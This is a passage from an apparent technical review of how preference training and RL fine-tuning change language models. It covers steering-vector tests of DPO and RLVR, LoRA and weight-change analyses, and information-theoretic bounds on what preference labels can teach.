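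For a restoration test, they subtracted $\lambda v^\star$ from the trained model's hidden states and gradually raised $\lambda$ from zero. Three scores fell steadily: the grade another language model gave the responses, the rate at which the responses matched the trained model's, and the accuracy of preference predictions. When $\lambda$ reached about 1, the scores were close to the base model's.

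They also ran a reproduction test by adding a vector to the base model's hidden states. Moderate strengths improved the grades and made the responses less toxic, but at higher strengths the responses strayed from the prompt.

### What the derivation proves

Raina and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect a single direction. A token's logit is the inner product of the final hidden state $h$ and that token's row of the output matrix, $e_k$. Its log-probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token. For a preferred token $w$ and a rejected token $l$, this term cancels:

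$$\log\pi(w\mid x)-\log\pi(l\mid x)=h\cdot d,\qquad d=e_w-e_l$$

Let $m$ be $\beta$ times the amount by which this gap exceeds the reference model's. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_h\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes $h$ along $d$, the difference between two rows of the output matrix.

This is correct but not specific to DPO. Any loss $f(h\cdot d)$ that depends only on the gap between the two logits has the gradient $f'(h\cdot d)\,d$, which lies along the same line. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred token pushes $h$ along $e_w-\sum_k p_k e_k$, where $p_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$. If the model is choosing only between $w$ and $l$, this equals $p_l\,d$, which has the same direction as $d$.

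The derivation doesn't give one direction for all prompts either, because $d$ changes with the pair. If the rows of the output matrix are equally long and perpendicular to one another, preferring "Sure" to "Sorry" pushes the hidden state in a direction perpendicular to the push from preferring "Paris" to "Lyon", and opposite to the push from preferring "Sorry" to "Sure". Two comparisons with the same winner but different losers push in directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The pushes would line up only if the same few tokens kept winning in the preference data.

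Real responses also contain many tokens. After the first token where two responses differ, the model's input is different for each, so the hidden states differ and the terms no longer cancel. The simple formula therefore applies only to that first differing token.

Finally, training changes weights, and hidden states move only as a result. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state on prompt $x$ with respect to the weights. To first order, a training step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ moves the hidden state on another prompt $x'$ by

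$$\Delta h(x')\approx-\eta\,J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_h\mathcal{L}(x)$$

Even if every gradient pointed the same way, the two matrices could turn the resulting shifts in different directions, so the evidence for one global vector has to come from the measurements.

### What the measurements prove

A cosine similarity of 0.94 still leaves room for considerable variation, because the part of the shift that points elsewhere is $\sqrt{1-0.94^2}$, or 34%, of the shift's length. If the shifts are about equally long, the small second singular value means this remainder is spread over a dozen or more directions. Any differences in DPO's effect from one prompt to the next, other than in strength, would be in that remainder.

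Cosine similarity also ignores how far each hidden state moves. After the singular value analysis, Raina and colleagues write the shift as $\alpha(x)\,v^\star$, with a strength $\alpha(x)$ that depends on the prompt. If $\alpha$ were large for harmful requests and close to zero for all others, the shifts would still be parallel, but most of what the model had learned would lie in the weights that compute $\alpha$. Subtracting the same multiple of $v^\star$ on every prompt would then remove too much on some prompts and too little on others, and an average score might not reveal this.

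The cosines need a baseline too, like the random adapter that scored 0.84 in Gröger and colleagues' tests. *D-STEER* reports neither such a baseline nor a comparison with a model fine-tuned only on the preferred responses. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the shared direction comes from DPO or from fine-tuning in general.

The training set-up may have favoured a shared direction. Raina and colleagues applied DPO directly to a base model, so part of the shift may be the model learning to reply as an assistant, which is much the same change on every prompt. They also set $\beta$ to 1, which penalises moving away from the reference model ten times as strongly as a typical value of 0.1, so the change may have been small enough for one vector to approximate.

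The subtraction test has a similar gap, because the paper doesn't try random vectors of the same length. The test's three scores measure how much of the trained behaviour is left, and a random vector that disrupted the model would lower them too. A better measure would be the KL divergence between the corrected model's next-token probabilities and the base model's, which would rise if the subtraction had only damaged the model.

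In the reproduction test, Raina and colleagues added $d = e_w-e_l$, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' unembedding rows, instead of the measured average $v^\star$. Adding $d$ to a hidden state always raises the preferred token's logit relative to the rejected token's, by the steering strength times the squared length of $d$, even in a model never trained on preferences. The paper treats $d$ and $v^\star$ as the same vector but reports no cosine similarity between them.

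Suppose DPO does move every final hidden state by the same vector. Apart from a normalisation step, only the output matrix comes after this point, so the vector would add a fixed amount to each token's logit. These amounts would be the same after a request for a bomb recipe as after a request for a bread recipe.

Such a list can still have different effects on the two requests. If the base model starts its reply with "Sorry" 10% of the time for the bomb request and 0.1% for the bread request, adding 3 to that token's logit raises these probabilities to 69% and 2%. This only works if the base model already distinguishes the two requests. A constant shift at the last layer would therefore strongly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, so the missing controls matter a great deal.

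### Looking inside preference training

Other studies look for the change inside the network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that using DPO to make a model less toxic bypassed the features that produce toxic text without deleting them. This fits with easy reversal, because a model whose bypass is removed doesn't need to relearn toxicity. But the model might use the bypass only in certain contexts, in which case it wouldn't be a constant vector.

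Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, tried to find the layers responsible. The experiment compared the base version of Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's Instruct version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the Instruct model's, and measured how much this favoured the preferred response:

$$\Delta\log p=\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x)$$

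The effect was largest around layer 8 of 16 and small in the early and late layers. Replacing the hidden states with random noise had almost no effect. Putting the base model's hidden states into the Instruct model also changed little, so the swap reproduced the effect of training but did little to remove it.

The small effect in late layers is a problem for the conclusion that alignment sits in the middle layers. A hidden state carries forward what all the earlier layers have computed, so swapping in the Instruct model's last hidden states should produce almost exactly the Instruct model's output. If that swap barely changes $\Delta\log p$, the Instruct model must barely differ from the base model on this measure. The peak at layer 8 would then come from a hybrid that behaves like neither model. This objection would not apply if Chaudhury swapped only what each layer adds to the hidden state,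 but the paper describes replacing the hidden states themselves.

Two other results are hard to interpret. A regression meant to confirm the location selected only layer 8, but with a coefficient of −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. Keeping only the four strongest components of the Instruct model's hidden states, which hold about 15% of their variance, gave the full effect. Discarding the other 85% should badly damage a model's predictions, so the unchanged score suggests that the score is a poor measure of aligned behaviour.

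Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one pair of models and a small set of examples. The Instruct model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so even a clearer result wouldn't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) examines which concepts a model uses to satisfy preference data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers can often label these directions, called features, by looking at the text that activates them.

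The team froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and trained an adapter to turn features up or down at one layer, depending on the input. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They then used a language model to sort the features into groups, including style (such as punctuation and lists) and alignment (such as ethics, safety and honesty), and switched off the adapter's control of each group. The table shows the preference loss, where lower is better.

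| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adapter without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adapter without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Adapter without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

The smaller model's adapter lost 58% of its improvement without the style features and 1% without the alignment features. For the larger model, the losses were 21% and 6%. A model can evidently satisfy much of this preference data through presentation, which is consistent with the LIMA experiments, where ratings favoured style.

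The adapter evidently lowered the loss in a different way from full training, so its result doesn't show that ordinary preference training works this way. The adapter cut the 9B model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 76% to zero, while a publicly released version with full SimPO training scored 78%. It also cut the model's win rate on general requests from 34.7% to 0.2%.

Ferrao and colleagues also found that fixed steering vectors couldn't lower the preference loss as far as an adapter that responds to the input. This is evidence that a single constant vector can't fully reproduce the effect of preference training, at least when it is applied at one layer. But they started from models that already behaved as assistants. If preference training makes one change that all prompts share and others that vary by prompt, those models may already have had much of the shared change.

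### Vectors fitted to models after RLVR

Research on RLVR has tested steering vectors more thoroughly, though the results may not carry over to preference training. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that had already had some post-training. They trained copies with RLVR on maths, science, code and instruction following. Then they froze the original models and trained one vector for each chosen layer, so that the steered original would imitate the copy.

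On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement from RLVR. This held whether training used the steered model's own responses or the copy's.

The vectors did much worse when the model to imitate had been trained in some other way, and in some cases the steered model collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the two models' output distributions. When the distributions were close, full fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors did about equally well. When they were further apart, full fine-tuning did best, then LoRA, then the vectors. A vector's success may therefore depend on how far training moved the model, whatever the training method. The DPO experiment is worth repeating with a much smaller $\beta$ to see whether one vector still fits.

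Fixed vectors also worked poorly near the output. The gradients there were about as large as in early layers, so weak training signals weren't the cause. Cai and colleagues suggest that when a vector is added early, the many layers after it can give it different effects on different tokens, whereas a vector added near the output has few layers left to do this.

To test the idea, they let the strength vary with the hidden state:

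$$h'=h+b\,\sigma(a\cdot h)$$

Here $b$ is still one fixed direction, but the learned vector $a$ determines how strongly to apply it at each token. This improved the results at all four late layers tested. A constant-strength version with the same number of parameters didn't help. Near the output, the learned strengths were mostly close to either 0 or 1, so the correction was usually either almost off or almost fully on at a given token.

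This appears to conflict with *D-STEER*, which reports that a constant shift works at the same depth where constant shifts did worst for RLVR. The two studies examine different training methods, and one tests removing a change while the other tests reproducing it. Cai and colleagues did not test RLHF and leave open whether their findings apply to it.

### What a single vector does

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained only steering vectors, either at every layer or at a single one. They used reinforcement learning on maths problems, without the imitation step. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with ordinary sampling and with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token.

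| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| One vector, last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 |
| One vector, layer 14 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 46.0 |

With sampling, a vector at every layer gives 97% of the gain from training all the weights, and a single vector at a middle layer gives 87%. But greedy decoding gives 36% of that gain without any training, so the vectors must work partly by making the model's choices less random, which a lower temperature can also do.

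A last-layer vector is fairly easy to interpret because it adds the same amount to a given token's logit at every position. Its largest effect was to make the model start its solution with "To". When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt and used the untrained model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. This part of the change therefore involves few parameters and mainly affects the first output token.

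This effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the token was "Step" and the last-layer vector gave about a fifth of the gain from full training.

Vectors trained on one model could also work in a related one. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and added them to the instruction-tuned version, which raised its accuracy from 13.4% to 23.2%. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned model itself gave 23.8%, so instruction tuning had evidently left this way of improving the model's maths almost intact. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the base model's vectors gave just over half the gain of the instruction-tuned model's own. Vectors from the maths version of the 7-billion-parameter model made the instruction-tuned version worse.

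### A vector that works may not be the one training used

Cai and colleagues also tested whether each layer has only one good vector. They trained one set of vectors, then a second set in which each vector had to be perpendicular to the first set's vector at the same layer, then a third set perpendicular to both, and so on. They tested each set alone. On science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%.

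Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. Suppose a hidden state has two components and the later layers use only the first. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both add 1 to the first component. If training had shifted the hidden state by (1, 0), both vectors would pass a behavioural test even though neither matches that shift.

The eight vectors are perpendicular, so the squares of their cosine similarities to any given direction add up to at most 1. At each layer, at least one of them must therefore be a poor match for the average shift that RLVR produced, with a cosine similarity of no more than about 0.35. A researcher who found that vector first would recover most of the improvement and might easily mistake it for the change that training made.

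The share of the improvement that the eighth set keeps depends on the model's starting accuracy. The eighth set would keep 80% of the first set's gain if the model had started at 40%, and 56% if the model had started at 55%.

Sinii and colleagues got a less favourable result. They trained perpendicular vectors at layers 14 and 15, but accuracy fell with each new vector, and none matched the original. The results might differ because Cai and colleagues steered several layers at once, so other layers could compensate for a poor direction in one, and because they optimised their vectors to imitate a trained model, which gives more detailed feedback than a reward for the final answer.

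A steering vector's success at one layer can't show that ordinary RLVR makes its change at that layer. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors separately at different layers, and at 25 of the model's 28 layers, the vector trained there gave 35% to 40% accuracy on its own. These vectors didn't all make the same change, because by the time the effect of an early vector reached a much later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there.

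### Image and video models

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful controls, though it studies eight image and video generators rather than language models. Other developers had improved these generators with reinforcement learning. The generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. The researchers added vectors to the original generators and trained the vectors to reproduce the improved models' predictions, without using the reward. The vectors differed between early and late steps but were the same for every prompt.

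Five of the eight models learned from reward models trained on human preferences, which is close to RLHF. The other three learned from automatic checks, as in RLVR. The table gives the share of the reward gain that two kinds of vector recovered: the average difference between the two models' activations, and vectors fitted by training.

| Model and reward | Kind of reward | Average difference | Fitted vectors |
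|---|---|---:|---:|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore, no KL penalty | Human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | Human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | Human preference | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 video, HPSv3 | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| SD3.5-M, legible text | Automatic check | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M, correct objects | Automatic check | 12.2% | 95.9% |
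| Wan2.2 video, visual puzzles | Automatic check | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The average difference is the same kind of vector as $v^\star$ in *D-STEER*. It recovered most of the gain for all five preference rewards, but very little for two of the three automatic checks. Preference rewards may favour a general look that suits nearly every image, while spelling the requested words correctly needs a more specific change. These results give some support to the idea that preference training produces a shared shift, but they come from a different kind of model and a different training method, since none of the eight training runs used DPO.

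Meral and colleagues ran the control that *D-STEER* lacks. For one PickScore model, they replaced each fitted vector with a random one of the same length. The fitted vectors had raised the score by 1.42 points, and the random ones lowered it by 4.70. The vector's direction clearly matters when adding an improvement. In a subtraction test, however, a lower score may not mean that the effect of training was removed, because a random vector of that size also does a lot of damage.

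A second control used random weight changes with about as large an effect as the real ones. Fitted vectors removed 44% and 33% of the prediction error for two random changes, compared with 87% and 69% for the corresponding real ones. So vectors match the effects of reinforcement learning about twice as well as those of a random change, but a substantial part of the match would appear with almost any fine-tuning.

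The fitted vectors also reproduced side effects of training. The PickScore model produced less varied images for each prompt, with 52% of the original diversity, and so did the steered model. The steered model's colours also became duller, by almost as much as the PickScore model's. A correction that reproduces both the wanted and unwanted effects of training is a much closer match than one that only reaches the same reward.

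But even a close match didn't identify a unique vector. On the legible-text task, fits from two starting points gave nearly equal gains (0.317 and 0.324), but the cosine similarity between their vectors was only 0.33.

It may seem strange that a constant vector can help a model write different words in different images. Meral and colleagues trace this to attention, the step in which each part of the image collects information from the prompt. Suppose an image position gives a share $m$ of its attention to the text. If every text position's key, the vector that attention compares with the image position's query $q$, moves by the same vector $\delta$, the share becomes $m'$, where

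$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=\frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

and $d_h$ is the length of the query. If $m$ is 0.2 and the exponent is 1, the share rises to 0.40. At another position, where the exponent is −1, it falls to 0.08. The vector is constant, but its effect depends on $q$, which the frozen model computes from the image and the prompt. When the researchers stopped image positions from reading the steered text, only 21% of the legible-text gain and 11% of the PickScore gain remained.

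Like the shift adapters that learned an arbitrary cipher, these vectors can supply something the original model lacked. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to models that had learned to draw six fictional people through supervised fine-tuning, and the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness. A LoRA with the same number of parameters did better on this task, but it had no detectable advantage on most of the reinforcement learning tasks.

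### Which weight changes act like a vector

Training changes a model's weights. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a theoretical paper from ICML 2026, shows when such a change has the same effect as adding a vector. Its result covers a simplified model with linear attention and rank-1 weight changes, the smallest that a low-rank adapter can make.

An attention layer does two jobs. The query and key matrices determine how much weight $a_j$ to give each earlier token. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix of the attention layer $W_O$ (not the model's final output matrix) determine what to write into the hidden state. If $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, the layer adds

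$$W_O\sum_j a_j\,W_V\,x_j$$

Now add a rank-1 change $bc^\top$ to $W_V$. The layer's output changes by

$$\Bigl(\sum_j a_j\,(c\cdot x_j)\Bigr)\,W_O\,b$$

The bracketed term is a single number, so the shift lies along $W_O b$ for every prompt. Similarly, a rank-1 change to $W_O$ always shifts the output along $b$.

A change to the query or key matrix alters the weights $a_j$ instead. The layer's output then changes by

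$$W_O\sum_j \Delta a_j\,W_V\,x_j$$

which is a mixture of whatever the tokens in the context contain. Its direction depends on the prompt, and it resembles a fixed vector only if the prompts themselves are alike. In the paper's experiments, changes to the value and output matrices produced shifts along exactly one direction. Changes to the query and key matrices spread the shifts over more directions, and had to be larger to affect behaviour as much.

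As with any rank-1 adapter, only the direction is fixed. The number in the bracket varies with the prompt and can be zero or negative. A rank-1 change to a value matrix therefore behaves more like the variable-strength vector that Cai and colleagues needed near the output than like an ordinary steering vector. It could also produce very high cosine similarities, like those in *D-STEER*, even if the shift were large for some prompts and close to zero for others.

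When all the attention matrices could change together, the query and key matrices contributed meaningfully, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output matrices. DPO on Llama 2 7B can change all four matrices in each of 32 layers, along with the other weights, and these changes aren't limited to rank 1. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect DPO to act as a single vector.

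## Low-rank adapters and the number of bits the change takes

A low-rank adapter is a bigger correction than a steering vector, and it often works as well as training every weight. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with reinforcement learning and found that adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. This result doesn't show that full fine-tuning also makes a low-rank change.

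But a matching adapter only proves that some low-rank change gets the same score. Suppose a weight matrix only ever receives multiples of the vector (1, 0), and consider two changes to it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first has rank 1 and the second has rank 2, yet they have the same effect on every input the matrix receives. They would differ only on an input such as (0, 1). Real matrices have thousands of columns, so there can be many more differences that a benchmark doesn't reveal.

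### Equal scores from different weights

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by applying singular value decomposition to the weight matrices. They compared the strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions in the original, and called a direction an intruder dimension if it had a low cosine similarity to every original one.

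In Llama 2 7B, adapters with ranks up to 256 produced intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never did, because it made small adjustments to directions that were already strong.

In RoBERTa, a smaller model, adapters and full fine-tuning reached equal accuracy on the new task, but full fine-tuning did more damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. The adapters' damage came largely from the intruder dimensions. For one Llama 2 maths adapter, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%.

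These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what preference training does to the weights. Finding out would require comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training.

### Few weights, nearly full rank

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of several public models before and after fine-tuning. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

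The changes were spread evenly over the layers and were not low-rank. In the smaller Tülu model, the change to each matrix had, on average, 99.8% of the highest possible rank. So DPO changed that model very differently from how a rank-1 adapter would, since a rank-1 adapter alters nearly every entry of a matrix but in a single pattern.

The change was also not small in absolute terms, since 18.6% of 8 billion weights is about 1.5 billion. Just listing which weights changed would take about 700 megabytes if their positions followed no pattern.

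Rounding may explain much of this. These models store weights as bfloat16 numbers, which are 0.00012 apart near 0.02, so a weight of that size rounds back to its old value if training moved it by less than 0.00006. Suppose training computed a small rank-1 change to every weight, meaning that every row of the change was a multiple of the same row. Rounding would erase some entries and enlarge others, which would break that pattern. The stored change could then look sparse and nearly full-rank even though the computed change was neither.

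Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the weights changed by two DPO runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% by chance. They suggest that training partly reuses a structure in the pretrained model. Rounding could also produce overlap, because bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so a change that would be rounded away in a large weight can persist in a small one. A random baseline that matched the weights by size would help separate the two explanations.

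They attribute the sparse changes to training data that resembled what the model already wrote. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty made almost no difference. Their explanation fits Cai and colleagues' finding that steering vectors worked well when training had kept the model's outputs close to the original's. A small change in the weights may therefore depend more on the data than on whether training uses preferences.

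### One direction in each matrix

A change can have full rank and still lie mostly along a few directions, because rank counts every direction with nonzero strength, however weak. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, measured this in Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on maths. In a typical matrix, the strongest direction held 18% of the change's squared length, compared with about 0.1% expected in a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

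Keeping only the strongest direction in each of 252 matrices preserved nearly all the improvement. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 62.0% before training, 76.2% after it, and 75.8% with one direction per matrix. Keeping two, four or eight directions gave between 75.4% and 76.0%, so differences of a few tenths are probably noise.

The other 82% of the change may still affect behaviour that MATH doesn't measure, or it may be able to produce much of the same improvement alone. Similarly, when Gröger and colleagues split LoRA's effect into an average and a remainder, each kept most of the gain. Testing Qwen3-8B with only the weaker directions would show whether they can produce much of the improvement in maths on their own.

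Ji and colleagues then applied the change to a different model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. They moved its language weights 5% of the way towards the maths-trained model, which raised its score on MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems, from 75.0% to 76.7%. Replacing the trained change with only its strongest directions, scaled to the same length, gave 81.0%. Random directions of that length gave 74.1% on average, below the unmodified model's score. The direction evidently matters, and the full change seems to contain parts that are useless or harmful in another model.

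Supervised fine-tuning also produced a fairly concentrated change, with 10% of the squared length in the strongest direction. None of the training in this study used preferences, so it is still unknown whether one direction per matrix can substitute for DPO.

### Thirteen parameters

Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA. They took the two strongest directions of each weight matrix, $U\Sigma V^\top$, and trained only a few numbers $v_i$ that determine how to recombine them:

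$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_i v_i P_i\Bigr)V^\top$$

The $P_i$ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices. Many weight matrices share the same $v_i$, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number, but that number changes nearly every weight in the matrices it controls. TinyLoRA therefore changes billions of weights by setting very few numbers, which is the reverse of what Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

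The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. The last column averages six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers, or 26 bytes, gave 66% of the average improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 numbers gave 87%.

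The paper's best-known result comes from a separate experiment, in which training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems raised accuracy on that benchmark from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. But the table above lists the untrained model at 88.2%. If that is the right baseline, reinforcement learning added about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The baselines might differ because of the prompt or the way answers were extracted, in which case part of the 15-point gain could come from learning the expected answer format.

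Comparing adapters of different sizes is also hard because larger ones can learn faster. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) notes that with a typical optimiser, each training step moves TinyLoRA's small matrices by a distance proportional to $\eta\sqrt{u}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u$ is the number of trained numbers. At the same learning rate, a step with 100 trained numbers would therefore move these matrices ten times as far as a step with one. To account for this, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best.

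They suspect that the model already had the knowledge and only needed a different style, such as longer answers. This is plausible because Sinii and colleagues got much of a steering vector's gain by adding the word "To" to the prompt. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five.

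### How much a preference label can teach

We can also put an upper bound on the information in preference training without looking at the weights. A label that marks one of two responses as better has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A hundred thousand labels carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, beyond the text of the prompts and responses. If the starting model, the text, the training code and its random seed are fixed, the labels determine the final weights, so training can produce at most $2^{100{,}000}$ different aligned models, even if each one differs from the original in a billion weights.

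Labels usually carry less than this because people's preferences are partly predictable. If we could guess each label correctly 70% of the time, a label would carry only about 0.88 bits on average:

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3\approx 0.88$$

The same limit applies to RLHF with a reward model. InstructGPT's developers collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits. If every ranking had covered four responses, the full set would have carried at most about 19 kilobytes. The reward model can then score millions of new responses, but those scores add no information about the raters beyond what the model learned from the rankings.

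The words "beyond the text" matter because the text can carry information too. If the responses came from the model being trained, the text adds little, because the model could generate it again from the same random seed. But many of Olmo 3's labels automatically favour the larger model's response, so they carry no information once we know which model wrote each response. For those pairs, everything the model can learn is in the text. Thinking Machines puts the information in typical training text at about one bit per token. At that rate, if 200,000 preferred responses averaged 500 tokens each, they would contain about 12.5 megabytes.

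Thinking Machines uses a similar argument to explain why rank-1 adapters are enough for reinforcement learning. The basic method samples a response $\tau$ and changes the weights along

$$G=A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$$

where $A$, the advantage, measures how much better the reward was than average. The model and the sampled response fix the gradient before anyone computes the reward, so only $A$ carries information about what the reward favours. In symbols, if $R$ is the unknown reward function,

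$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)$$

The left side is the information that the update gives about $R$, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage can take only two values, $H(A)$ is at most one bit per response, however long the response is. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every token can carry information.

In the Llama experiment, about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each gave at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter has nearly ten times that many parameters, which is more than enough to store it. The actual amount of information may be much lower, because a model that never gets a problem right always receives the same reward and learns nothing from that problem.

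DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, produced about 5.3 million responses in training. If the reward for each response carried one bit of information, the rewards carried 0.66 megabytes in total. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this training changed 14% of the model's weights, or tens of billions of them. Counting changed weights would therefore greatly overstate how much the model could have learned from the rewards.

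### Few bits can have large effects

A fine-tuning change that carries little information can still change a model's behaviour a lot. Suppose a base model answers half of medical questions like a careful doctor and the other half like someone selling a quack remedy. A single bit is enough to choose between the two, and choosing the doctor changes half of the answers.

A small number of bits can't teach a large amount of arbitrary detail. The table of random digits for a million customers takes 3.3 million bits, so 100,000 labels on the model's own responses, which carry at most 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes), couldn't teach it. But a harmful tendency can be simple. "Agree with the user" is a short rule that applies to nearly every conversation, and it takes far less than 12.5 kilobytes.

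*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, suggests why reinforcement learning works so well with so few bits. All the bits from the reward concern the task, whereas most of the far larger number from pretraining help to predict words that have little to do with success at any given task. The post adds that in a large model, a small change in the weights can change behaviour a lot. Even so, according to the post, reinforcement learning can only reach abilities a few bits away from the base model and couldn't teach language from scratch.

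Morris and colleagues explain their supervised results in much the same way. A written solution doesn't indicate which of its features made it correct, so a model has to learn the irrelevant ones too, and a 13-number adapter is too small to store them. If this is right, the adapter size needed depends partly on how efficiently the training signal identifies the task, so it isn't a pure measure of how much the model had to change.

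### The shortest program that does the task

The bound from labels applies to whatever preference training teaches. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information a model needs to reach a particular score, whatever method supplies it. They call their shortest-program measure task complexity. For a task $T$ at score $\delta$, without access to a model, it is

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

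$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is the same quantity when the program can use a model with weights $\theta$ that doesn't count toward its length. Without a model, a program that solves school maths problems would presumably have to be very long, since it would need code for interpreting English. With a model, it might only need to contain instructions for the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is small.

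They built three kinds of program. The first contains compressed training examples, which it decompresses and uses to fine-tune the model before answering the test questions. The second contains the weights of an adapter, and the third contains a compressed prompt.

The model itself compresses the text, using $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which it assigns probability $p$. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015, so text that the model predicts well takes very few bits to store. Adapter weights take 16 bits each, although one variant also learns how precisely to store them.

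The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the size of its data or weights file. It doesn't include software libraries, which count as part of the computer, or the work of finding the program.

Some of the programs are very short. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

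The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits. If these two programs were prompts, their contents took only 654 and 288 bits, which is hardly enough to teach a model arithmetic or French. The contents probably showed the model which task to do and what an answer should look like, much as the URIAL prompt does for conversation.

By the same accounting, the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take 208 bits, far less than any script that could load them.

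Longer programs helped much less. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with 1.2 million bits, so a program 275 times as long added only 6 points. In general, prompts did best at the shortest lengths, compressed examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

### What later training adds

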